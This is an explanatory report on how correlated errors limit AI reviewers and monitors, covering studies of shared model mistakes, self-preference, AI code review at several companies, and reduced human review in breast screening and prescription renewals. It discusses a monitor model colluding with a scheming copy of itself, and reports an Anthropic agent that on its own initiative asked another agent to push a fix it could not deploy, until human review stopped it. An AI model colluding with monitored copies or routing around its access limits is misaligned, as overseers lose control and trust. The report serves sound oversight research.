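Suppose two reviewers have miss rates *a* and *b*, and *r* is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if a miss by one tells us nothing about the other, and with equal miss rates it is 1 if they miss exactly the same actions. The share of harmful actions that both miss is

joint miss rate = *ab* + *r*√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*))

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared weaknesses. If each reviewer misses 10% of harmful actions, the first term is 1% and the square root is 9%. Two independent reviewers would therefore both miss 1% of harmful actions, but a correlation of 0.5 would raise that to 5.5%.

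| Correlation between misses | Harmful actions that both miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 0.75 | 7.75% | 22.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses the same formula and notes that the joint miss rate can't exceed the better reviewer's miss rate. Adding a second reviewer with the power to block therefore can't let more harm through, but it does add false alarms. Two reviewers that each block 0.4% of harmless actions could together block up to 0.8%.

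A less accurate second reviewer is sometimes the better addition, because its mistakes overlap less with the first reviewer's. If the first reviewer misses 10% of problems, adding one that misses 20% independently lowers the joint miss rate to 2%. Adding one that misses only 5%, but whose misses have a correlation of 0.3 with the first reviewer's, lowers it to about 2.5%.

### Whether language models err together

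Most research on whether models' mistakes overlap tests them on questions with known answers, not on agents' actions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and 349 models on about 12,000 from another. When two models both got a question wrong on the first leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some overlap is unsurprising, since a tempting wrong option would attract people too. But errors overlapped more between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies.

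Those percentages leave out every question that only one of the two models got wrong, so they can't serve as *r* in the formula. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured *r* among 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It averaged 0.46 on a mix of easier tests and 0.38 on a harder one. If two reviewers of agents' actions had a correlation of 0.4 and each missed 10%, the second would catch a little over half of what the first missed. Nobody has published that correlation for auto mode and Auto-review.

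Better models may not solve the problem of overlapping mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. More capable models made more similar mistakes, after adjusting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Suppose two reviewers each improve from a 10% miss rate to 5%, while the correlation between their misses rises from 0.3 to 0.6. The share of problems they both miss falls only from 3.7% to 3.1%.

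Adding more models to a panel helps less and less. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies judge how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other. Answers counted as correct if they matched the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A panel of *k* judges with average correlation *r* is worth about *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent judges, which comes to 2.2 here. Adding more models with the same average correlation could never raise this above about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

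Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagree, so some of the models' "errors" were defensible minority opinions. But the panel was equivalent to only two independent judges on another test, where the right answers did not depend on majority opinion.

Average correlation can also understate how often all the models in a group fail on the same problem. In a larger comparison, Chen found that all 67 models got the same 17 of 330 maths problems wrong (5.2%), whereas the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%. The true figure may be lower, because errors in the answer key or grading software would produce the same result. Chen had already replaced one grading program that marked wordy models' answers wrong.

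Using a second reviewer from a different company seems to help only a little. The most correlated pair on Kohli's panel, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 downloadable models judge true and false claims, and read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. When the verdicts were read another way, that share rose slightly. Much of the overlap came from the models' individual error rates, which pairing different families does not improve.

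A company can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave two models a claim and its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, they share an error, because the claims can't both be true. The method misses every case in which both models confidently accept the false claim and reject the true one, so it gives only a minimum for the number of shared errors.

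### Models that judge their own work

When the agent and the reviewer are the same model, the reviewer may also favour the agent's work. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising US doctors. The same eight then ranked all the answers to each question without being told who wrote them. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models did. All eight favoured their own answers, including those whose answers ranked among the weakest. Telling the models who wrote each answer made the effect slightly smaller. In simulated consultations with patients, the effect was about half as large.

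Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, offer a more ordinary explanation for much of the earlier evidence of self-preference. If a model can't solve a problem, it will also struggle to tell a right answer from a wrong one, and may pick its own by chance. They compared how often a judge voted for its own wrong answer with how often it voted for another model's equally wrong answer. Correcting for this removed about 90% of the self-preference in the experiments they repeated, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. Their models were mostly older and smaller than those Ansari and colleagues used.

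Ansari and colleagues compared judgements of the same answer, so differences in answer quality can't explain their result. But if a model wrongly identifies a drug as the right treatment, it will both recommend the drug and approve the recommendation, without any favouritism. In a review loop, the error gets through whether the cause is favouritism or confusion, so the harm is much the same, but the remedy differs. Replacing the reviewer with another model that finds the problem just as hard would remove favouritism but not confusion.

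The conversation in which a model reviews work can matter more than who wrote it. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), ten models rated identical actions either in a fresh conversation or as a follow-up in the conversation that produced them. They tended to rate an action as safer or more correct in the follow-up. In one setting, they were five times as likely to approve unsafe code that a model had written after a prompt injection if they reviewed it in the follow-up rather than in a fresh conversation. Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect. A fresh conversation largely avoids the problem, and Claude Code and Codex both use a separate reviewer.

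Khullar and colleagues also found that the bias was often weak or absent when models rated work that wasn't their own. A company that tests its reviewer on a fixed set of other models' actions could therefore overestimate how well an agent will review its own actions.

When a second model reviews code, its ability seems to matter at least as much as its origin. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 wrote solutions to 116 programming problems. One of the two models then reviewed each solution without running it, and could rewrite it.

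| Program written by | Correct without review | Correct after review by Claude Opus 4.7 | Correct after review by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude repaired 26 of GPT-5.5's 33 faulty programs, and GPT-5.5 itself repaired 21 of the 33. Some of that self-repair may come from having a second attempt. Each model repaired three of Claude's ten faulty programs, so the outside reviewer did no better than Claude there, though ten is a very small number. GPT-5.5 also broke 13 of Claude's working programs. A reviewer that can only block programs would not have broken them, but it might have rejected them.

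Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, is more favourable to mixing models. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing by Claude Opus 4.6. Two fresh Claude reviews both found 52% of the errors that either one found. For reviews by different models, the overlap was 37% to 46%. A Claude review and a review by another company's model together found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two Claude reviews found 42.7%. But the mixed pair did not clearly beat two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from adding a better reviewer rather than a different one. The Claude results are also less reliable, because Song had no raw outputs for them and discarded one run whose origin was uncertain.

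### Copies watching copies

In March 2026, OpenAI described a system that uses GPT-5.4 Thinking to monitor the company's own coding agents. The choice of monitor soon drew an objection. Companies monitor models because they don't fully trust them, and if OpenAI's strongest model began to scheme, a copy of it acting as the monitor might deliberately fail to report the scheming.

An OpenAI researcher who works on the monitor agreed that the company needed to watch for and measure collusion, but thought the strongest models were the best choice for now. The main problem OpenAI had seen was agents fixating on completing a task, or appearing to, and a monitor isn't trying to complete the agent's task. The researcher added that OpenAI checks each session several times with different monitors, including older models.

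Adding older models as reviewers is sensible, but they may be too limited to follow what a newer agent is doing, and because they come from the same company, they may have learned some of the same habits. A smaller version of the current model might be worse, because companies often train small models on the outputs of large ones, which could pass on the fault the small model is meant to detect.

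We can learn little about collusion from correlations between ordinary mistakes. Two copies could differ on thousands of routine cases and still both stay silent in the one case where a model was acting to protect itself. Companies can study this by instructing an agent to hide what it is doing and checking which monitors notice, though a model that hides its actions on instruction may behave differently from one that does so without being told to. Khullar and colleagues found that models judged their own actions leniently with no sign of a plan, which suggests that something similar can happen without scheming.

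Anthropic divides the work differently when it reviews code. In *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Jason Clinton, the company's deputy chief information security officer, describes several review agents, each with a narrow focus and access to records of past incidents. Clinton says the agents "do not share biases and blindspots" but gives no measurements to support this.

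The claim is too strong if the agents run on the same model. When Kohli reworded the judges' instructions or reversed the order of the possible answers, the panel remained worth about 2.2 independent judges. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered that to 1.9. However, Kohli's judges all had the same job, while Anthropic's agents look for different things. If one agent checks who can read customer data and another checks outside software packages, the second may notice a problem that the first never looked for. Narrow instructions can prevent misses caused by divided attention, and access to past incidents can supply missing facts. Neither helps if the underlying model doesn't recognise a certain flaw as a flaw. Planting errors and counting how often every agent misses the same one would show how much overlap remains.

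Separate agents can also start working together. After a model upgrade, an Anthropic agent that investigated incidents but could not change code messaged another Claude agent on Slack and asked it to push a fix. A step that required human review stopped the change. Clinton concluded that an agent's limits have to cover its access to other agents, regardless of its instructions.

### What a person adds to an AI reviewer

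In Anthropic's study of 1,053 paid testers, the testers and an AI reviewer judged the same planted commands, so their mistakes can be compared directly. Anthropic published how many commands each side blocked and how many only one side blocked, which is enough to work out how many both blocked and how many both missed.

| | AI reviewer blocked it | AI reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
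| Person blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person allowed it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The AI reviewer alone caught 937 commands, or 89.0%. If either the AI or a person could block a command, together they would have caught 943, or 89.6%. The extra six catches would have required people to keep answering every prompt.

People caught six of the 116 commands that the AI reviewer allowed. If their misses had been independent of the AI reviewer's, they would have caught about 16 (13.6%). Both probably tended to mistake the same commands for harmless ones. But Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, and if the 116 misses came from only a few, the shortfall could be specific to those commands.

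Overlap explains only a small part of the poor result. Even if the testers' misses had been fully independent, the combined catch rate would have been about 90.5%. The testers added little mainly because they caught so few dangerous commands overall.

An attentive expert could add much more. If a person caught half of what the AI reviewer missed, the combined catch rate would rise from 89.0% to 94.5%. The testers' results don't show whether an expert could do this, because the testers were answering routine prompts on someone else's project with no warning of danger.

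The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, so they did not cover cases that depend on whether the user consented to an action. The user has the greatest advantage over the AI reviewer in those cases, so their mistakes should overlap less.

Some evidence suggests that people bring more varied judgement than models do. Kohli estimated that a panel of ten people was worth four to six independent judges, about twice the estimate for the nine models. That comparison favours people, because the majority view of the same group counted as the right answer, and it doesn't measure how far people's errors overlap with a model's. Kohli leaves open whether panels that mix people and models would do better.

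Any such benefit also depends on which actions a person sees. If the AI reviewer shows a person only the actions it blocked, that person can correct its false alarms but can't catch harmful actions it allowed. A useful experiment would give engineers commands that the AI reviewer had wrongly allowed, mixed with harmless ones from a project they know well, and count how many of the wrongly allowed commands they stopped.

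## What happened when AI took over code review

Some companies no longer require a person to approve every code change, and several have published the results. Code review is a convenient case to study because a company can count how many changes it later had to undo.

### What code review is for

In code review, a programmer opens a pull request with a proposed change, and a colleague reads it before it joins the shared code. The colleague can comment, ask for corrections or approve it. The obvious purpose is to find defects, but reviewers also learn about parts of the system they didn't write, and approving a change makes them partly responsible for it.

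According to *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026), human reviewers used to keep up with new code largely by luck. A senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. An agent can now produce a thousand lines in less time than a person needs to read a paragraph.

### Output doubled and reviewers fell behind

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached that goal in the tenth month. It was then producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

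| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that an AI reviewer checked | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that a person approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

These shares don't show the growth in volume. For every 100 pull requests before, there were about 310 afterwards. Human reviewers commented on roughly 39 of the 100 and 65 of the 310, so the amount of careful human review increased. But the number of pull requests that no person reviewed also rose, from about 11 to about 99.

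Code quality did not obviously suffer. Reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. Developers were also no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next two weeks. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not against a slow one. A team reverts a change only when someone notices a problem and undoing the change is easier than fixing it, so the count of reverts misses code that is hard to maintain or has a security hole nobody has found.

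Other organisations are under similar pressure. At Meta, the number of changes per developer rose by 51% in a year, while the share reviewed within 24 hours fell. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI, but the gap disappeared after adjusting for differences between contributors. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

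### How AI code review works

Anthropic released a code reviewer for its customers in March 2026. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) explained that code output per engineer at the company had grown 200% in a year and that customers' developers were skimming many pull requests. When a developer opens a pull request, several agents search it for bugs in parallel. The system then checks their findings to remove false alarms, ranks the rest by severity, and posts a summary and comments on specific lines. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Introduces Agent-Based Code Review for Claude Code*, a review takes about 20 minutes on average and costs $15 to $25.

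Companies usually give each agent a narrow job. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, uses up to seven agents to review changes for subjects such as security, performance and documentation. A coordinating agent removes duplicate findings and decides how serious the rest are. At Intercom, a customer-service software company, one agent checks whether a change does what its description claims, and another looks for logic errors.

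Intercom's reviewer also traces what a change will do elsewhere in the program, which people rarely have time for. In a trial on old pull requests, it flagged a one-line change to the text on a page. Staff assumed the flag was a mistake, but the new wording contradicted a rule that another part of the program enforced.

The verification step matters because a false alarm can waste an engineer's time or prompt a needless change. At the software company Honeycomb, a review bot reported a "high-severity race condition", a bug in which the timing of two operations causes them to interfere. An engineer who knew the code replied that the cache stored only directory names, so the fault could not occur. The severity label would have made the report more persuasive to someone who didn't know the code.

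Anthropic now requires its code review agents to write a proof that each finding is valid. On the team that builds Claude Code, other agents vote on the findings before the system posts them. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) reports that one pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight. The team had to limit the process, and the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change.

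### More comments, but not necessarily fewer defects

After Anthropic adopted the system internally, the share of its pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. These figures suggest the comments were useful, but they don't measure how many bugs remained.

Suppose 100 pull requests contain 20 serious bugs. A reviewer that comments on 16 pull requests and finds 10 of the bugs is better than one that comments on 54 and finds 5. The 1% figure is similarly limited, because it counts only findings that someone marked wrong and leaves out every bug the agents missed.

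The number of comments also depends on the size of the changes. Anthropic's reviewer found issues in 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, averaging 7.5 issues each. It found issues in 31% of those with fewer than 50 changed lines, averaging 0.5. A company whose pull requests got larger would therefore see more comments even if its reviewer had not improved. At the company He and colleagues studied, the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

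The developer who writes as paddo has some evidence about the bugs that AI review misses. Between 20 September and 27 October 2026, models from other companies reviewed code changes 51 times after Claude had reviewed them. In 29 of these reviews, the second model found a serious bug that Claude confirmed when it checked the code. One such bug could make the program count a refund twice. However, 12 of the 29 reviews came from a single large pull request, and some of the bugs may have entered the code after Claude's review. About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong.

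Anthropic advises customers to compare the defects they catch before merging with those that reach production, and it has partly done this for its own work. According to Clinton, its automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai and missed the rest. This figure is much more informative than a count of comments, because these bugs had got past the earlier checks and caused real trouble. The checks might catch a smaller share of new bugs, since Anthropic's review agents can consult records of past incidents, and Clinton doesn't say whether the test withheld them.

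### When a person still reads a change at Anthropic

Anthropic sorts its code by risk and decides how much review to automate for each part. As of August 2026, some entire codebases still required human approval. A new AI reviewer starts in "shadow mode", drafting comments for a person to approve, until the security team trusts it. The team also tries to slip malicious changes past it. Once a reviewer can approve changes by itself, the system logs the reasons for each approval, and people check a sample weighted towards riskier changes. Clinton gives no figures for how often these checks find a bad approval.

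The Claude Code team described its own review process in October in *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026). Claude writes about 90% of the team's code. Before a pull request is opened, Claude runs the tests and a second agent reviews the change in a fresh conversation. Every pull request then goes through automated tests, an AI review for bugs and a separate security review. An unresolved finding from either review blocks the merge.

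A classifier then decides whether zero, one or two people must approve the change. A person must always approve changes to some parts of the code, including billing, the program's automatic updater and the files that control its tests. An agent's approval never counts as a person's. Anthropic's staff use most merged changes before customers do, and the team can switch off a faulty feature quickly.

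The team wants most pull requests to merge with no more than one person involved, and that person can be the author. It tracks how often changes are reverted or cause incidents, to check that it isn't just moving work from review to repair. Between June and September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share reverted fell by more than 40%.

That result is encouraging, but the team changed several things at once, and Wang does not isolate the effect of removing human approval. A lower share of reverted pull requests also doesn't necessarily mean fewer failures. If pull requests exactly doubled and the share reverted fell by exactly 40%, the team would have 20% more reverts. Quick rollback limits the harm from most of these, but it does not help with a leak of customer data.

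### Automatic approval at Meta and Intercom

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system at Meta that had reviewed more than 535,000 code changes and merged more than 331,000 of them. One model predicts how likely each change is to cause an incident, and a language model reviews the code. If either flags the change, it goes to a human reviewer. Changes that RADAR reviewed had one-third the revert rate of other changes and one-fiftieth the rate of production incidents.

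Most of that difference could come from how Meta chooses the changes. By default, a change that a person wrote qualifies only if its predicted risk is among the lowest 5%. Adams and colleagues illustrate the risk model's aim with an example in which it flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The other 40% would be among the unflagged changes, so a flagged change would be 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, before any AI reviewer had read either. Adams and colleagues accept that their comparison is not causal, but it does show that Meta could find a large group of changes that rarely cause trouble, for which human review probably added little.

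Intercom's results are the most widely quoted. By spring 2026, its AI reviewer evaluated about 60% of pull requests and approved 19.2% of the total without a human reviewer. Over 11 months, Intercom doubled its deployments while downtime from faulty code changes fell by 35%. Clinton cites these figures together as support for automated review, but automatic approval can't explain most of the fall in downtime, because it had been running for only a few weeks, according to Fin's *2×*, an account by Intercom's chief technology officer.

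The approved changes were also small. Eighty-six percent had 20 lines or fewer, and Intercom started with the lowest-risk kinds, such as minor bug fixes and removing feature switches that were no longer needed. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports no reverts in a pilot of just over 100 pull requests. Even if the true revert rate were 3%, about one in 20 pilots of that size would have no reverts.

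Intercom also reports that 0.53% of AI-written changes to its backend were reverted, compared with 5.39% of those written by people. These rates compare who wrote the code, not who approved it. Agents now drive more than 93% of Intercom's pull requests, so the few that people still write may be unusually difficult.

These figures may come from the same company as the study of 802 developers by He and colleagues. That study does not name its company, but the company also sells customer-support software, and its chief technology officer set the same goal in the same year. Without more information, the two accounts shouldn't be counted as separate successes.

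Elsewhere the clearest benefit is speed. *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* describes more than 500 pull requests over three months at the marketing software company Customer.io. Pull requests the AI approved took 33 minutes, compared with 3.5 hours before the system existed. Those it rated high-risk went to people and took about a day. Deitke (2026) reports in *Teaching Engineers, Trusting AI* that a risk-assessment bot at the language-learning company Duolingo helped cut the time to merge from 18 hours to 12 without raising defect rates.

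Automatic approval is also becoming an ordinary product feature. *GitHub Puts Copilot in the Approval Seat for Pull Requests* (Smith, 2026) reported that GitHub's Copilot could approve pull requests by September 2026. Anthropic's code reviewer could not approve anything when it launched in March. By late November, the company was testing Claude Ship, which can approve changes if a team allows it, according to KBY Technologies' *Claude Ship*. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has adopted an open-source system modelled on RADAR for changes by its maintainers.

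A company could accidentally let code through without human approval. Anthropic warns customers that GitHub can count a bot's approval towards the number a pull request needs. To keep a person involved, a company has to require approval from a named owner of the code, make sure that owner is human, and keep agents from using the owner's login.

### Responsibility and shared knowledge

Intercom holds whoever ships a change responsible for it. That person must watch the change go live and be ready to reverse it, and can ask for a human review at any time. This makes clear who is accountable, but one person now carries a responsibility that two used to share, and may not fully understand what the agent wrote.

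AI code review has not replaced what developers learned by reading colleagues' code. In Atomic Object's *Here’s What I’m Learning from a New Policy on AI Code Review*, a developer describes a client's team where an AI approval is now enough to merge a change. The developer had used reviews to learn unfamiliar parts of the system and see how others thought, and was sad to lose that. On the Claude Code team, nobody keeps a complete mental model of the code, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026).

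This loss could eventually make AI reviewers harder to correct. The Honeycomb engineer could dismiss the false alarm because he knew what the cache contained. If fewer people read code, fewer will be able to dismiss false alarms, and a revert rate measured over a few months would not show the change.

### The incident-response agent

Human approval has also stopped an agent from getting around its own limits. When an alert goes off at Anthropic, a Claude agent reads the production logs, looks for the cause and writes a report, sometimes with a draft fix. It can only read those logs, create documents and post in company channels, so it can't deploy the fix itself. It once posted in a channel, on its own initiative, to ask another Claude agent to push a fix, but a human review stopped the change.

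Clinton doesn't say whether anything was wrong with the fix, so it may have been correct. The human reviewer was useful because Anthropic had reserved the decision to deploy for a separate process, which two agents together were about to bypass. The case therefore supports keeping human authorisation at the boundary of a sensitive system, but gives little evidence about whether people find bugs that AI reviewers miss. It also shows a weakness of risk tiers, because if a classifier had rated the same change as needing no human approval, nobody would have been there to stop it.

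Anthropic did not respond by banning agents from talking to each other, which is now normal on its Slack.

### Did companies bring human sign-off back?

Amazon is the best-known possible case. In early March 2026, its shopping site had several outages, including one in which more than 22,000 users reported problems. The Financial Times then reported on an email from Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site's technology. According to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026), the newspaper said junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes.

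Amazon denied this, telling Rogelberg that junior and mid-level engineers do not need such approval. Wharton's account of the episode treats the senior reviews as something Amazon introduced, but the company has not confirmed them. Both the email and the denial could be genuine if Amazon considered the rule and never adopted it.

The role of AI in the outages is disputed too. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that an internal document for a meeting about the outages had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but that someone deleted the reference before the meeting. Amazon says only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools, and it attributes that incident to the advice from the outdated wiki. It also says that none involved AI-written code, and that its systems let a user's error spread further than it should have.

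An earlier dispute concerned a December 2025 disruption, in one region, to a tool that Amazon's cloud customers use to track their costs. The Financial Times blamed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. GeekWire reported that Amazon acknowledged the disruption but blamed a person who had set up access permissions wrongly. Tighter permissions would have helped in either case.

None of these accounts describes an AI reviewer approving a bad change, so Amazon's outages are not evidence that automated code review failed. The reported sign-off rule would have added a check on work done with AI rather than taken approval away from an AI reviewer.

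Meta has a confirmed way to return approval to human reviewers for particular kinds of change, but not for the whole company. Many of its automated changes come from "runbooks", sets of instructions for a task such as removing unused code. A runbook's changes can merge without a person's approval only if it has caused no production incidents in the past 60 days and has a low rate of reverts and human rejections. After some runbooks caused incidents, Meta permanently barred them from automatic merging, so a person has to review their changes.

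## What happened in medicine, content moderation and public services

Software companies can usually undo a bad change quickly and count how often they have to. A missed tumour or a false fraud charge is harder to notice and much harder to correct. Organisations have still cut back human review in breast screening, content moderation and public benefits, and Utah plans to do so for prescription renewals. The results so far range from a successful randomised trial to two notorious failures of automated government systems.

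### Breast screening: one reader instead of two

In Sweden's national screening programme, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether AI could make most second readings unnecessary. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading, and excluded 19 from the final analysis.

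A commercial AI system scored each mammogram in the first group from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The ASCO Post adds that the system highlighted suspicious findings for the radiologists. The AI therefore never cleared a woman without a radiologist reading her scan.

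About 90% of the scans went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. That works out to about 110 readings per 100 women instead of 200, or 45% fewer. The trial measured a 44% reduction.

The number of cancers a programme finds does not show how many it misses, so the researchers counted interval cancers. These are cancers that doctors diagnose after a screening found nothing, either before the next screening or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, January 2026) reports the final results.

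| Measure | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening caught) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists with AI support made the extra detections without recalling many more healthy women. In an interim analysis of the first 80,033 participants, cited in *Augmentation or erosion?*, the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups, and radiologists recalled 2.2% of women when they used AI and 2.0% when they did not.

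MASAI, a non-inferiority trial, found that screening with AI support was not worse than the old method by more than a margin set in advance. Interval cancers were also 12% less common with AI support (roughly 82 cancers, compared with 93 without it), but *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, notes that this difference was not statistically significant. The rise in sensitivity was significant.

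AI support found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women but reduced interval cancers by only about 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the additional cancers probably would not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Some may never have caused harm, in which case finding them exposed women to treatment they didn't need. The expert panel thinks a real benefit is more likely, because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Interval cancer rates can't show how many of these women will live longer.

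MASAI supports removing one of two readers, which is a much smaller step than removing both. There is some evidence on removing both from ScreenTrustCAD, another prospective trial. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI alone found 98% as many cancers as standard reading in that trial, which was within its margin for being no worse. Because MASAI tested an AI system that worked, it does not show whether a lone radiologist would notice if the system deteriorated. Most participants in the heart-sound experiment did not notice when theirs did.

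### Prescription renewals: a rule for withdrawing doctors

Utah is testing a plan that would eventually remove doctors from most individual decisions to renew prescriptions. In October 2025 the state signed an agreement with Doctronic, whose chatbot can renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, and the service launched in January 2026. State law normally reserves these decisions for licensed professionals, but Utah can temporarily waive such rules to test an AI product.

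People disagree about how much doctors contributed to refills before. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) says each refill requires a reassessment, so that the doctor can adjust the dose, check for side effects and interactions, and make sure the drug still works. In its proposal, included in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), Doctronic says clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. Both may be right, because the board is describing how refills should be handled, while Doctronic is describing common practice.

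A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. Doctronic checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database, and the chatbot then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and whether the drug is working. If it finds no problem, it approves a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Complicated or contradictory cases go to a doctor, and patients can ask for one at any point.

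The agreement withdraws doctors' review in three phases.

| Phase | Patients covered in the original agreement | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives it |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

Pharmacists provide another check, because they can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors. Under the company's proposal, a language model would also review every conversation, including those for renewals that no doctor samples.

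The state has since tightened the rule for leaving phase one. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now moves forward separately, only after 250 prescriptions within that group and the state's approval. Under the original rule, most of the first 250 patients could have been taking blood pressure pills, and the company would have learned very little about blood thinners before doctors stopped approving renewals in advance.

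Checking a fixed number of prescriptions is still a poor test without a pass mark. Doctronic's original agreement listed measures such as how often doctors agreed with the AI, but set no minimum. A later agreement with another company, Legion Health, sets minimums. The Utah Department of Commerce says doctors must agree with Legion's system on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, which allows at most four disagreements in the first batch and nine in the second.

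Doctronic's results from its first five months would not have met Legion's standard. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives them as percentages, converted below to numbers per 1,000 requests.

| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| The AI recommended renewal | 720 |
| The first doctor agreed | 655 |
| The first doctor wanted more information, but a second doctor accepted the renewal | about 43 |
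| Neither doctor accepted the renewal | about 22 |
| The AI passed the request to a doctor | 280 |
| The doctor agreed that this was necessary | 193 |
| The doctor thought the AI was being too cautious | 87 |

The first doctor agreed with 91% of recommended renewals, and at least one of two doctors accepted 97%. The 97% figure is less useful because a second doctor saw only the cases in which the first hesitated, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. A fairer test would also have sent a second doctor some of the renewals that the first had approved.

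Agreement may also overstate how safe the renewals were. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If the chatbot failed to ask about a symptom, the doctor might have had no reason to suspect it. But doctors also disagree with one another, and Utah officials reported in *Healthcare AI*, the state's slides for the medical board, that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. The officials also reported that an independent evaluation had begun.

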